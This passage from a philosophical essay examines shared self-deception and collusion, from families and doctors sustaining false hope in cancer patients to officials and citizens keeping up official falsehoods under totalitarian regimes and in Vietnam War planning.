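Unlike a flatterer, who may not care whether his praise is true, the friends and relatives of someone with a serious illness care a great deal whether she will recover. When they reassure her, they often believe what they say. If they are wrong, several people hold the same false belief, and each may hold it partly because the others do.

### Two friends and a diagnosis

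The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman with cancer who believes that her prognosis is good. She is afraid of dying, so she attends to signs of recovery and discounts ample evidence that she will not recover. A friend who cares about her has similar fears and wishes, and comes to the same belief in the same way. Each then supports the other's belief without realising it. In 1988, the philosopher William Ruddick called this joint self-deception.

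The patient, Ruth, is planning a holiday, so her friend Clare assumes that the doctors have been encouraging. Ruth notices that Clare, who is usually sensible, doesn't seem worried. Each takes the other's confidence as evidence about the cancer, although both are confident only because they want Ruth to live. Plutarch's flatterer provides equally worthless corroboration, but unlike Clare, who is sincere, he chooses his words to please.

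People can also share a self-deception without depending on each other. According to Roy Dings, whose 2017 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, self-deception is social only if other people are instrumental to it, so that the person would not have deceived herself without them. If Ruth and Clare would each have believed in the recovery without the other, their self-deception is not social. If a bad scan shakes Ruth's confidence and she regains it only by spending her evenings with Clare, her self-deception is social. It is joint if Clare, in turn, would have faced the truth without Ruth's good spirits.

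Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, explains that Dings distinguishes two ways of using other people for this purpose. Ruth uses a situating strategy if she seeks out hopeful friends and avoids gloomy ones. She uses a persuasive strategy if she makes her friends hopeful, perhaps by keeping quiet about the scan, and then takes comfort in their hope.

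Taken literally, Dings's condition excludes too much. If Ruth's sister would have reassured her if Clare hadn't, then Ruth would have deceived herself even without Clare. But Clare did in fact keep Ruth's hopes up. The condition works better if it applies to everyone around Ruth as a group.

If other people are the only or main cause of a false belief, the person has been deceived, perhaps unintentionally, but is not self-deceived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that Ruth's family asks the surgeon to speak only to them, and then tells Ruth that he removed a harmless growth. Ruth has no evidence to the contrary and would believe them whatever she hoped to hear.

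*Communication in cancer care*, an overview focused on India, cites a study in which husbands or other relatives hid the diagnosis from two thirds of women with cervical cancer. Relatives often assumed that the women could not cope with the news, but most patients prefer to know.

If Ruth would have given up her belief without Clare's reassurance, and also without her own wish to live, it can be hard to say which is the "main" cause. It is more useful to ask whether she can get contrary evidence. She is deceiving herself if she can and her wish leads her to avoid or misread it, however much help she has, but not if other people have kept the evidence from her.

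Pallimed's *JCO on hope & truth-telling* (2009) quotes an oncologist's essay about a young woman who was dying of cancer and would not discuss what was happening to her. Her family more or less arranged with the oncologist that nobody would ask or tell. When he visited her at home, she was in bed with a drip in her arm, and she asked him with a big smile whether he believed the chemotherapy would work. Her sister whispered to him that the drip contained only folic acid.

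If the woman believed that she was receiving chemotherapy, other people had deceived her, since a patient can't tell by looking what is in a drip. Her hope of recovery is different, because she could have asked her oncologist about it and avoided the conversation. Her avoidance also made it easier for other people to deceive her about the drip. A patient can therefore be deceived about one thing and self-deceived about another. Her question to the doctor may even mean that she had doubts about both the drip and her recovery.

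### What everyone knows and nobody mentions

Ruth and Clare both believe Ruth will recover. In other families, everyone knows the patient is dying and nobody mentions it. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy calls this kind of arrangement "negative collaboration" and thinks that people who lie to themselves often have a partner who collaborates in this way.

Dupuy's *Not to Know What One Knows* starts from Sartre's account of bad faith as lying to oneself. An ordinary liar relies on other people being unable to see his intentions. Someone who lies to himself can see his own intentions, so Sartre faced the static paradox. He ruled out separating the deceiver from the deceived in time because he took them to be parts of a single project.

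Freud's followers would say that the truth is hidden in the unconscious. Sartre rejected this because the mental censor that keeps the truth out of consciousness would have to know what it was keeping out. He argued instead that belief is unstable. Someone who becomes aware that he merely believes a thing no longer quite believes it, so a person in bad faith can both believe and not believe what he tells himself. Dupuy objects that this returns Sartre to the paradox he was trying to escape. He suspects that the fault is Sartre's assumption that bad faith never comes from outside the person.

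Dupuy's alternative begins with a two-person example borrowed from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study communication. Peggy wants John to mend her hair dryer but doesn't want to ask. She takes it apart and spreads the pieces around her so that John will realise she is putting on an act and wants his help. John realises this but thinks Peggy doesn't know he has. He can therefore ignore the hair dryer without seeming rude, and if he mends it, she owes him nothing because she never asked.

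A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Peggy and John both know that she wants help, but this is not common knowledge, because John is wrong about what Peggy knows. The same can happen when someone is dying. Suppose Ruth and Clare both know that Ruth is dying, but neither knows that the other knows. Clare talks about next summer and Ruth joins in, each to spare the other.

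Dupuy believes that whole societies do something similar, and that French social scientists have described it as a society lying to itself. In many societies people present gifts as free and generous, although everyone is obliged to give, accept and give in return. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu told of a Kabyle worker in Algeria who asked for money instead of the customary meal at the end of a job. His request treated the meal as a payment and so revealed a secret that everyone was keeping.

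These arrangements avoid both paradoxes of self-deception, because each person knows the truth and is uncertain or mistaken only about what the others know. But Dupuy does not mention that this solution also removes the self-deception. If Ruth and Clare both know that Ruth is dying, neither is deceived about it. At most, each has a false belief about what the other knows. Dupuy has described a shared pretence, which is easier to explain than self-deception because it requires less.

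His suggestion about individuals is more helpful, though in this essay he only raises it as a question. If Ruth suspects the truth but does not know it, she can go on hoping without having to defend her hope, as long as Clare and the doctor avoid the subject. Their silence removes the occasions on which she would probably have to give up her false belief, though it is not the source of that belief.

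### Whether self-deceivers can deceive each other

Ruddick took an example from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, in which Nikolai's relatives sit around his deathbed. They all want him to die quickly and try to hide it by continuing to give him medicine and look for new doctors. Tolstoy writes that they "deceived him and themselves and one another". Wehofsits argues that this combination is surprisingly hard to make sense of.

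In her view, a person deceives others only if she consciously intends to and is aware that she does not believe, or at least is not convinced of, what she conveys to them. Like Mele, she thinks that self-deception requires neither of these things. The difficulty arises when the same person deceives herself and others about the same fact. Suppose that Ruth tells her children that the treatment is working:

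- If Ruth has persuaded herself that it is working, she tells her children what she believes. She misleads them, but she does not deceive them in Wehofsits's sense.
- If she has admitted to herself that it isn't working, she deceives her children but no longer deceives herself.
- If she deceives her children so that their cheerfulness will restore her own hope, she has to forget where the cheerfulness came from. It is worthless as evidence to someone who remembers producing it with a false story.

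The last possibility is the most interesting, because Ruth would be deceiving people whose belief then helps to sustain her own. But the more clearly she knows that she is deceiving them, the less their belief can support hers.

Wehofsits's way out is to separate the two deceptions in time. Applied to Ruth, the sequence she proposes would run as follows:

1. Ruth deceives herself that the treatment is working.
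2. A scan forces her to admit that it isn't.
3. She tells her children that it is, and they believe her.
4. She forgets that she deceived them.
5. Their optimism helps her to believe again that the treatment is working.

The sequence contains no contradiction, because Ruth never deceives herself and her children at the same moment. Forgetting is its weakest step, since a patient with a few months to live has little time to forget a lie about something so important. Wehofsits also mentions other processes that might link the stages, such as vivid imagining and rehearsing false information, and these seem more likely here. After telling twenty visitors the same hopeful story, Ruth may find it easier to believe than she did at first.

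This bears on the strongest of the four claims about the deceived, that they are among the deceivers. The car buyer who repeats the seller's excuse to his family and ends up believing it fits Wehofsits's sequence, because he is first a deceiver and later one of the deceived. The philosopher Amélie Rorty went further and concluded that the line between deceiving oneself and deceiving others is arbitrary. Wehofsits disagrees, and her example supports her, since describing how Ruth moves from one to the other requires distinguishing them.

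Her difficulty does not affect joint self-deception between friends. Clare sincerely believes what she tells Ruth, so she isn't deceiving Ruth in Wehofsits's sense, and Ruth isn't deceiving Clare. They aren't accomplices either, because neither knows what she is helping to do.

The difficulty also does not arise when the helper knows the truth and the self-deceiver does not. Wehofsits describes a despotic boss who wants to hear that he is brilliant. His employees know he is not, but they pretend to agree because they depend on his goodwill, and this helps him deceive himself. A doctor who knows that a patient is dying and lets her hope for a cure is in a similar position, though the doctor's motives are usually kinder.

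### The treatment calendar

The Dutch researchers Anne-Mei The, Tony Hak and their colleagues studied how such hopes develop in *Collusion in doctor-patient communication about imminent death* (2000). In a four-year ethnographic study, they followed 35 patients with small cell lung cancer on the ward and in the outpatient clinic of a university hospital, observing what people said and did instead of giving them a questionnaire. The patients usually developed what the researchers called "false optimism about recovery" during their first course of chemotherapy.

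According to the summary in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012), doctor and patient moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment options and the schedule. The schedule gave them both something definite to discuss. A patient thinking about her next blood test and course of treatment is not thinking about what will happen when the treatment stops, and her doctor does not have to bring it up.

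The patients also played a part. According to The and colleagues, many people who fear a poor prognosis do not ask for precise information and do not take it in when a doctor provides it. Mele describes similar behaviour in people who look away from unwelcome evidence. The doctors, however, presumably knew how the disease was likely to end. If so, the patients may have been deceiving themselves with the doctors' help, but not jointly with them.

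Some of the optimism may not have been self-deception. In a later article, *Radiographic images and the emergence of optimism about recovery* (2003), the same team reported that when what patients felt conflicted with what their doctor told them, X-ray images convinced them that the doctor was right. They learned to trust clinical evidence more than their own bodies. Most people would consider it sensible for a patient to believe an encouraging X-ray over her own tiredness. If she then concludes that she is cured, her mistake is due in good part to what the doctor chose to show her and how he explained it.

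*Information from physicians and retention of information by patients*, a later interview study, reports similar collusion and gives some patients' reasons for not asking questions. These patients had noticed that their health was declining, and some had prepared themselves for bad news. One said that doctors "can't really tell" when someone will die. Another said that he could be killed by a car even if he weren't ill, which is true but treats a very likely death as an ordinary risk. A third, who thought the doctors were sweet, did not want to burden them further.

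Patients who prepare for bad news and then do not ask for it seem to suspect the truth and choose not to pursue it. This is a mild and sympathetic form of complicity. It supports the claim that some of the deceived know or suspect the truth and help the deception anyway. The cases of the trusting listener and most recipients of flattery did not support that claim. The patient who wanted to spare her doctors also fits Dupuy's account, in which each side protects the other by keeping quiet.

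Relatives often take part too. *Communication with Relatives and Collusion in Palliative Care* describes a "recovery plot", in which patients and relatives talk about treatment and recovery to spare each other distress, and encourage the medical staff to do the same. They leave out the prognosis and the possibility of death.

Calling all these cases "collusion" can hide important differences between them. According to *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*, a review of research on collusion, most authors use the word for a secret agreement to withhold information, usually about the prognosis. Others use it when patients hesitate to ask and doctors do not tell. A patient whose family and doctor have secretly agreed to withhold her prognosis has been deceived, but she has not colluded with anyone.

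### How many patients expect a cure

In the largest of these studies, Weeks and colleagues surveyed 1,193 American patients whose lung or colorectal cancer had already spread by the time of diagnosis. All had chosen chemotherapy, which cannot cure the disease at that stage but can relieve symptoms and prolong life by weeks or months. Four to seven months after the diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. About 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give the accurate answer, "not at all likely".

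These figures include patients who were not confident of a cure, because Weeks and colleagues also counted "a little likely", "don't know" and refusals to answer as inaccurate. They acknowledge that some patients may have sounded more optimistic to an interviewer than they felt.

In the survey, patients also rated how well their doctors had listened, explained things and treated them with respect. Those who gave higher ratings were more often wrong about the chemotherapy. Among lung cancer patients, 61% of those who gave a score below 80 out of 100 were wrong, compared with 74% of those who gave a perfect score. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 72% and 85%. After adjusting for other differences between the patients, Weeks and colleagues found that those who gave a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of an inaccurate answer.

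The researchers suggest that patients see doctors as better communicators when the doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy. If so, patients unintentionally give doctors a reason to encourage false hope, much as Lear rewarded his elder daughters for exaggerating. But the researchers did not record what the doctors said, and hopeful people may give everyone higher ratings, including doctors who told them the truth.

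Later studies have produced very different figures. A Spanish study of several hospitals, *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, found that 74% of patients with advanced cancer had inaccurate beliefs about whether treatment could cure them. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of inoperable advanced lung cancer, 78% of patients rated the chance of a cure above 50%, while oncologists did so for only 21% of patients. By contrast, most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer in *Relevant Study* understood that their treatment aimed to control the disease or its symptoms, and only a few thought it aimed at a cure.

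Part of the variation may come from what patients were asked. Weeks and colleagues note that earlier surveys, most of which asked about the goal of treatment, found fewer mistaken patients. A patient may know that her doctors are not aiming for a cure and still think she has some chance of being cured.

### Poor information or wishful thinking

A patient is not deceiving herself if nobody has clearly told her that the treatment can't cure her. Doctors may find it hard to break bad news, and patients may misunderstand what doctors do tell them. *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* gives the example of a doctor who says the cancer is "responding". He means the treatment is having an effect, but the patient may think it is curing her.

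Some of Weeks and colleagues' results support this explanation. After adjustment for education, income and other factors, the odds of an inaccurate answer were nearly three times as high for Hispanic and black patients as for white patients, and more than four times as high for Asian patients and Pacific Islanders. Differences in culture or in how doctors talked to these patients are much more likely reasons than a stronger wish to live. When the researchers counted only "very likely" as a mistake, the odds of making it were about half as high for patients with a college degree as for those who had not finished high school. This too suggests that understanding matters, since education presumably does not reduce the wish to survive.

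Other results are harder to explain by poor information alone. Weeks and colleagues cite several studies in which oncologists usually did tell patients that their disease was incurable. In their own survey, patients who had finished their first course of chemotherapy were not significantly less likely to be wrong than those who had not. The mistaken belief therefore seems to survive both disclosure and experience in many patients, as it would if they were motivated to keep it. But a vague or hurried disclosure could have much the same result.

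Surveys could separate the two explanations better if they included a question about whether the same treatment could cure a stranger with the same scans. A patient who knows it could not, but expects it to cure her, has the relevant information and is not applying it to herself. If she expects the stranger to recover too, she has probably misunderstood the treatment.

A well-informed patient who hopes for a cure may not be deceiving herself. Ruddick (1999), in *Hope and Deception*, accepts that doctors routinely support false hopes, often with the family's help. But he points out that patients often base their hopes on what is possible, while doctors are more concerned with what is probable. Someone who knows that recovery is extremely unlikely but hopes to be the exception has no false belief about her chances. Ruddick adds that some of these hopes rest on denial or self-deception, and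 argues that even hopes based on deception can help people lead a life they have chosen.

Whether relatives share the patient's false belief matters for joint self-deception, but most of these surveys questioned only patients, or patients and doctors. *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* also questioned relatives. At the first round of treatment, 9 of the patients (21%) and 13 of the family caregivers (36%) expected a cure. These numbers are small, and the caregivers may have known less than the patients did. But if relatives are often more hopeful than patients, a patient who begins to doubt her recovery may find it hardest to tell the people closest to her.

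## Official falsehoods in a totalitarian state

In a totalitarian state, people may have to repeat aloud things that neither they nor most of their listeners believe. This differs from families who never mention a diagnosis, who keep quiet about something they know. Hannah Arendt, in a passage reprinted by the art platform e-flux, wrote that political lies used to concern real secrets or intentions, but modern ones often concern things that practically everybody knows.

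Falsehoods like these support the conspiracy view only if the people who tell them and the people who hear them keep them up together. That seems plausible, since it is hard to see how the falsehoods could last without the hearers' help. But a group of liars may also conspire against everyone outside it, and in that case the hearers are victims.

### Koyré's conspiracy in the open

In *Réflexions sur le mensonge* (1943), the Russian-born philosopher and historian of science Alexandre Koyré described a conspiracy against outsiders. He argued that totalitarian regimes put lying first because of how they see the rest of the world. The essay appeared in English as *The Political Function of the Modern Lie* (1945).

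Koyré starts from a double standard. Most societies condemn lying among their own members but allow it against enemies, as a weapon. He then imagines the enmity getting worse:

1. A group that considers itself permanently at war makes a habit of lying to outsiders.
2. If it believes that the enmity lies in the nature of things, for example between races, it comes to regard such lying as a virtue.
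3. If it also lives among its enemies and deals with them every day, it may survive only by going into hiding. Its members then have to lie constantly about who they are and what they want.

In a secret group of this kind, everyone assumes that public statements are meant for outsiders. A loyal member therefore shows his trust in the leader by refusing to believe what the leader says in public.

Koyré argues that totalitarian parties are conspiracies, even though they operate in broad daylight. They wear uniforms, hold rallies and want the whole nation to join. A party that needs the masses has to act openly, but its leaders can still hide their real aims by revealing them only to an inner circle. These insiders know that the party's doctrines, promises and treaties are false, so contradictions between them cause no alarm. They admire the leader for lying so well. Everyone else, including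 most of the party's own members, takes the statements at face value. As Simeon notes in *Alexandre Koyré*, Arendt drew on the essay and described totalitarian regimes as secret societies established in broad daylight.

Koyré also describes how leaders exploit the wish to be an insider. They tell different groups different things and let each group think that it alone has heard the truth. The members of each group enjoy feeling superior to everyone who has been fooled, which makes them less likely to suspect that they have been fooled too.

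The leaders can even mislead people by telling the truth. Hitler set out his programme in *Mein Kampf* and then carried it out. Koyré argues that he announced it because he knew his opponents would not take it seriously. Philosophers call this a double bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a joke about two travellers on a train. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. If the trick had worked, Pavel would have deceived Trofim without lying to him.

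Koyré gives no evidence that Hitler planned his announcements as a double bluff. Hitler may have published his aims to attract supporters, and his opponents may have discounted those aims because they seemed too extreme or out of a strong desire for peace. In that case his opponents misled themselves, as Ekman thinks Chamberlain did.

If the leader sometimes tells the truth in public, the insiders can't simply assume that his public statements are false. Koyré says that they know his real thoughts by a kind of intuition, but intuition can be wrong. Some of them were probably as mistaken about the leader as the crowds they looked down on.

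Koyré gives the deceived a small part in their own deception. He writes that propagandists succeed by repeating themselves and by flattering people's passions, hatreds and fears, so the hearers' wishes contribute. But he attributes their belief mainly to an inability to think, and finds the leaders' contempt for them fairly justified. The inability to think explains very little, because he also defines "the masses" as the people who cannot think and treats their belief in the leaders' promises as proof that they cannot. He takes the regimes' success as a sign that their subjects believed them, although people who cheer and obey may only be pretending.

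### Havel's greengrocer

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel wrote about people who pretend. He thought the official ideology no longer had much influence on people in most of the Soviet bloc.

Havel's main character manages a fruit and vegetable shop. He puts a sign in the window, among the onions and carrots, with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" Head office delivered the sign with the vegetables. He has never thought much about the unity of the world's workers, but if he left the sign out, someone might accuse him of disloyalty. Havel interprets the sign as the manager's way of telling his superiors and any potential informers that he is obedient and should therefore be left in peace.

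Nobody reads the slogan in the greengrocer's window. A woman who stops there could say whether the shop has tomatoes, but she probably hasn't noticed the slogan. She may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier, and the greengrocer won't notice hers when he visits. Still, both of them know that such slogans are everywhere. The slogans form what Havel calls the "panorama" of everyday life, which reminds people what everyone else does and what will happen to them if they don't do it too. By putting up a sign, each makes it a little harder for the other to refuse, and in this way, Havel writes, "each helps the other to be obedient."

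This is a conspiracy between tellers and hearers only in a loose sense. The greengrocer and the office worker have made no agreement, and the only aim they share is a quiet life. But each helps keep the official fiction going, and each is both a teller and a hearer. Havel calls them victims and instruments of the system.

Koyré describes an inner circle of leaders who see clearly and deceive everyone else, but Havel thinks that even the more enlightened leaders lose sight of reality because they must always speak in official formulas. Arendt similarly thought that deceivers can come to believe their own lies. Havel believes this loss of touch with reality is one reason Alexander Dubček's reforming government lost control of events in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

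### Nietzsche's shared convention

Friedrich Nietzsche made a claim that can sound like Havel's but is much broader. In *On Truth and Lies in a Nonmoral Sense*, written in 1873, he argued that being truthful means lying according to a fixed convention. No two leaves are quite alike, and people can call them all "leaf" only by ignoring the differences. The word doesn't copy anything in nature either, since it began with a sensation that gave rise to an image, which in turn gave rise to a sound. Over many centuries people forgot that they had invented their words and concepts this way, and came to think that these described things as they really are.

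If Nietzsche is right, everyone who speaks a language takes part in a lie. His claim is about language itself, so it applies to true statements as well as false ones. "This is a leaf" is as much a lie in his sense as "this was a free election". The lie he describes involves no liar in the ordinary sense, because nobody remembers the truth and hides it.

Nietzsche relies on the ordinary distinction elsewhere in the essay, where his example of a liar is a man who calls himself rich when the correct word is "poor". That man misuses the conventions of language, and so does an official who calls a rigged election free. Nietzsche's theory of words therefore can't show that the official's listeners share in his lie.

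### Whether anyone is lying

The greengrocer doesn't strictly lie, because "Workers of the world, unite!" is an exhortation and lying requires a statement. He is really telling his superiors that he is obedient, which is true. Havel's other examples are better test cases. Officials called military occupation "fraternal assistance" and presented farcical elections as the highest form of democracy. Suppose an employee has to stand up at a meeting and say the elections were free, when everyone in the room knows they were not.

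She is telling a bald-faced lie, which the traditional definition does not count as lying. Philosophers who do count it need another way to distinguish lies from jokes and play-acting.

Jennifer Saul proposes that a liar says something she believes to be false while taking herself to be in a "warranting context", where a speaker guarantees that what she says is true. Saul finds it "somewhat reasonable" to say that statements a totalitarian state demands are not genuine lies if everyone has to make them and knows that they are false. But she calls the case tricky, because it is unclear whether the speakers guarantee anything.

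Times Higher Education's review of her book, *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, raises the question of what marks a context as one where people have implicitly promised to tell the truth. This matters for the employee's meeting, which may look like a place where people vouch for what they say because it has a chairman and someone taking minutes, even though nobody there would rely on the employee's word.

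Roy Sorensen thinks that people like the employee do lie. For him, lying is just asserting what one does not believe, and a statement can be an assertion even if nobody present could believe it. It needs only "narrow plausibility", which means that someone with no other information might believe it. During the Iraq war, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital told a journalist "I see no uniforms", although the journalist could see patients in uniform. Someone who had only the doctor's words might have believed him. Similarly, a foreigner who read only the minutes might believe that the elections were free.

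Jessica Keiser replies that such speakers assert nothing. The doctor isn't expressing a belief of his own, and he can't hope to change what the journalist believes, because both know his words are false. If she is right, he isn't lying even by Sorensen's definition.

Andreas Stokke's account of assertion fits the meeting particularly well. He thinks that to assert something is to propose that everyone accept it for the purposes of the conversation, which they can do without believing it. For example, two party guests may talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else. Similarly, the employee proposes that her colleagues carry on as if the elections had been free. But if she proposes only this, she may just be inviting them to join in a pretence, and it is not clear that such an invitation is an assertion.

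Bald-faced lies may also involve more deception than these examples suggest. The overview chapter *Bald-Faced Lies* reports that ordinary speakers often judge them to be both lies and deceptive. *Intentionalism and Bald-Faced Lies* (2020) argues against Stokke that some of them are irrational attempts to deceive. That might explain why a cornered student denies cheating, but it probably doesn't explain why a whole population repeats official phrases.

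Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify the audience. Statements that "everyone" sees through usually reach a few people who don't, such as children, foreigners or convinced party members. Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, point out that some people believe even the brazen falsehoods that they attribute to Donald Trump and Boris Johnson. The employee doesn't deceive her colleagues, who treated the sentence in the minutes as an empty ritual. But if a ministry sends the minutes abroad to persuade foreign readers, its officials are using the same sentence to conspire against outsiders, as in Koyré's account.

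Koyré rightly argues that totalitarian regimes lie, even though their ideologists rejected objective truth and called a statement true if it served the race, the nation or the class. Some observers concluded from this that the regimes were beyond the distinction between truth and lies, but leaders who tell the inner circle one thing and the crowd another must still be able to make that distinction.

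### What the slogans produce

If hardly anyone believes the slogans, the authorities must have another reason for requiring them. One is that repeating them shows obedience. An implausible slogan may even show this better, because a person who repeats a plausible one might simply agree with it. Another reason is that the slogans help create the panorama, which leads everyone to expect everyone else to comply. Neither reason depends on a false belief, since the greengrocer is obedient and his neighbours do comply.

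The slogans also give people an excuse. Havel writes that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display the words "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient" in his window, even though they would be true. With the official slogan, he can ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting, which helps him hide from himself that he is acting out of fear.

If so, he may be deceiving himself about his motives while having no illusions about the slogan. He has plenty of evidence that he is afraid, but his wish for dignity leads him to ignore it. On Mele's account, he is self-deceived if he comes to believe as a result that he put up the sign out of goodwill towards the workers. Many of his neighbours may have the same excuse, and none of them has any reason to challenge his. This would be a collective self-deception in the summative sense. But Havel invented the greengrocer and reports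 no interviews with real shopkeepers, some of whom may have known they were afraid.

### Mistakes about what other people believe

People can also misjudge each other's opinions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants or opinions under social pressure. When many people do this, each sees how the others behave but not what they think, and may greatly overestimate how many support the regime.

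Suppose ten shopkeepers in a street display the slogan and none of them believes it. Each would take his sign down if he expected at least four of the other nine to do the same, because the authorities could hardly replace five shopkeepers at once. But each sees nine signs in other windows and guesses that six of them belong to believers. That leaves only three people who might join him, so he keeps his sign up. All ten signs are still there the next morning, and no one has a reason to change his guess.

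If the shopkeepers learned that none of them believed the slogan, each would know that the other nine might join him. They would still have to find a way to act together, but they would no longer think they were too few.

In Kuran's model, people also differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose two of the ten shopkeepers will take down their signs once they see one other sign gone, and the other eight need to see two, three, four and so on up to nine. All the signs stay up, because nobody will go first. Then one of the two boldest quarrels with an inspector and removes his sign in anger. The other bold one follows, then the shopkeeper who needed to see two signs gone, and so on until all ten signs are down. If the second shopkeeper had needed to see two signs gone instead of one, only the angry man's sign would have come down. One refusal can therefore have very different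 effects on two streets that look identical and where people privately want almost the same things. Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

The example also bears on Havel's claim that a single refusal threatens the whole system. He imagines that the greengrocer stops putting up slogans and starts saying what he thinks, showing everyone that they can live differently. Whether this has any effect depends on how much encouragement other people need. Havel was arrested in May 1979, and the Czechoslovak regime lasted another ten years. Change came faster in Poland, where the Solidarity activist Zbigniew Bujak recalled that people at the Ursus factory thought his group was crazy to speak so openly, but that by August 1980 the rank and file saw its members as leaders. This is how such a chain reaction would look from inside, though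 we can't tell from Bujak's recollection what caused it.

Official falsehoods could probably survive even if no one were mistaken about what others believe. In Havel's account, the people who punish the greengrocer mostly act without conviction, because others expect it of them or because they would otherwise come under suspicion themselves. The greengrocer may know this, but he also correctly expects them to obey, and that may be enough to keep him displaying the slogan. The slogans are more secure when people also overestimate how much others believe them.

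When people make Kuran's mistake, each gives the others misleading evidence about his own opinions and is misled by theirs. This resembles the strongest of the four claims about the deceived, that they are also deceivers. But the greengrocer puts up his sign to satisfy his superiors, and he may not care what his neighbours conclude from it. Deception is usually defined as intentional, so by that definition he misleads his neighbours without deceiving them. Everyone on the street can end up with a false belief that they all helped to cause without intending to.

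### Compliance under threat

The main objection to calling the greengrocer complicit is that he has little choice. Some philosophers make a similar objection to calling coerced statements lies. Alan Donagan held that only a freely made statement can be a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others argue that a witness who gives false testimony for fear of being murdered makes no genuine assertion, even under oath.

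Being ordered to say something false does not by itself stop it from being a lie. *Apparatus of Lies*, a White House document about Saddam Hussein's propaganda, attributes the remark "It is not a lie when you are ordered to lie" to a senior Iraqi biological weapons official. On the traditional definition of lying, she was wrong if she said things she believed to be false and wanted UN inspectors to believe them.

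The greengrocer faces more than a bare order but less than a threat of violence. If he refuses, he will lose his post and work in the warehouse for less pay. He will also lose his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, his superiors will harass him, and his children may find it harder to get into university. Havel thinks that the greengrocer still bears a little responsibility, that a prime minister bears much more, and that nobody is completely innocent. Williams (2018), in *The Greengrocer's Kin*, observes that this seemingly powerless man who shares responsibility for an unjust system recurs in Havel's writings.

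As the objection says, contributing to something does not by itself make a person complicit in it, since an accomplice must at least suspect that he is helping. Havel says that the greengrocer and the office worker put up their signs more or less without thinking. If they have never considered what thousands of such signs do together, they contribute without being complicit. A greengrocer who understands the signs' combined effect can reply that his own makes almost no difference, and he is probably right unless others are waiting for someone to be the first to refuse.

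But the threat can't excuse everyone equally, because much of it comes from other people who are complying. The manager who moves the greengrocer to the warehouse may be protecting his own job, but he is also carrying out a threat against someone else. An informer who reports an empty window to keep himself out of trouble also knowingly helps to punish a neighbour. The greengrocer does not do that by putting up a sign, however much the pressure reduces the blame on either of them.

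## War planners and a space agency

Havel's greengrocer could doubt the slogan in his window and still have good reason to display it. Officials in a democracy have less to fear from the truth, but they too may act for years on claims that contradict the reports they receive. American planning for the Vietnam War and the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger are two well-known cases. In both, people who spread a falsehood also acted on it, and it is hard to tell whether they were lying, mistaken or deceiving themselves.

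### The lie that takes in its author

Arendt (1967) argued in *Truth and Politics* that political lying had changed in a way that made self-deception more likely. Statesmen traditionally lied to deceive an enemy about a particular matter, while they and their fellow diplomats knew the truth and could preserve it among themselves. A modern political lie supports an image meant to replace reality, and leaders often direct it at their own public. One of her examples is Charles de Gaulle's policy of treating France as one of the victors of the Second World War.

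People who create such an image find it hard to keep hold of the truth because they live among people who accept the image. Arendt illustrates this with a medieval anecdote. A sentry sounded a false alarm one night to scare the townspeople. They all rushed to the walls, and the sentry himself was the last to join them. Arendt concludes that the more people a liar convinces, the more likely he is to believe his own lie, since it takes a strong character to hold on to something that nobody else believes. She adds that a liar who has deceived himself seems more trustworthy than a cold-blooded one.

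The sentry treats the crowd's alarm as evidence of an enemy, though he caused it himself. A patient makes the same mistake if she tells her children a false story that makes them optimistic, forgets that she did so, and then takes comfort in their optimism. But the sentry presumably doesn't want an enemy to be there. Unless fear distorted his judgement, he simply lost track of where the alarm came from, which most philosophers wouldn't call self-deception.

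Arendt considered self-deception worse than lying to others, because a liar who knows the truth at least preserves it in his own mind. Once he believes the lie, he and the people he has deceived defend it together, and they may feel more threatened by members of their own group who mention awkward facts than by the enemy. This resembles the conspiracy view, because tellers and hearers jointly maintain the falsehood. But they do so after coming to believe it, so unlike the inner circle in Koyré's open conspiracy, they are not accomplices in the ordinary sense.

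In Arendt's account of the modern lie, the people who first devise an image still know that they want to deceive someone, and the self-deception comes later, as the image spreads. *Why Does Hannah Arendt Lie?* therefore slightly overstates her view when it describes the modern lie as ultimately an act of self-deception.

### What the war planners believed

A few years later, Arendt could check her ideas against a detailed record. Robert McNamara, as secretary of defense, had commissioned a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, which filled 47 volumes. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, leaked it to the press, and The New York Times published parts of it in 1971 as the Pentagon Papers. Arendt discussed them in *Lying in Politics*, which The New York Review of Books published that November.

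Arendt was struck by how often official policy contradicted accurate intelligence reports. According to the domino theory, for example, if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. When President Johnson asked about this in 1964, the CIA answered that probably no other country in the region would quickly fall, except possibly Cambodia. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two advisers seem to have taken the theory literally. Arendt says other officials kept using it anyway, in their own reasoning as well as in public.

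Officials also claimed that a communist conspiracy was directing the insurgency in South Vietnam from outside. Yet in 1961 intelligence analysts had estimated that 80 to 90 percent of about 17,000 Viet Cong fighters were local recruits.

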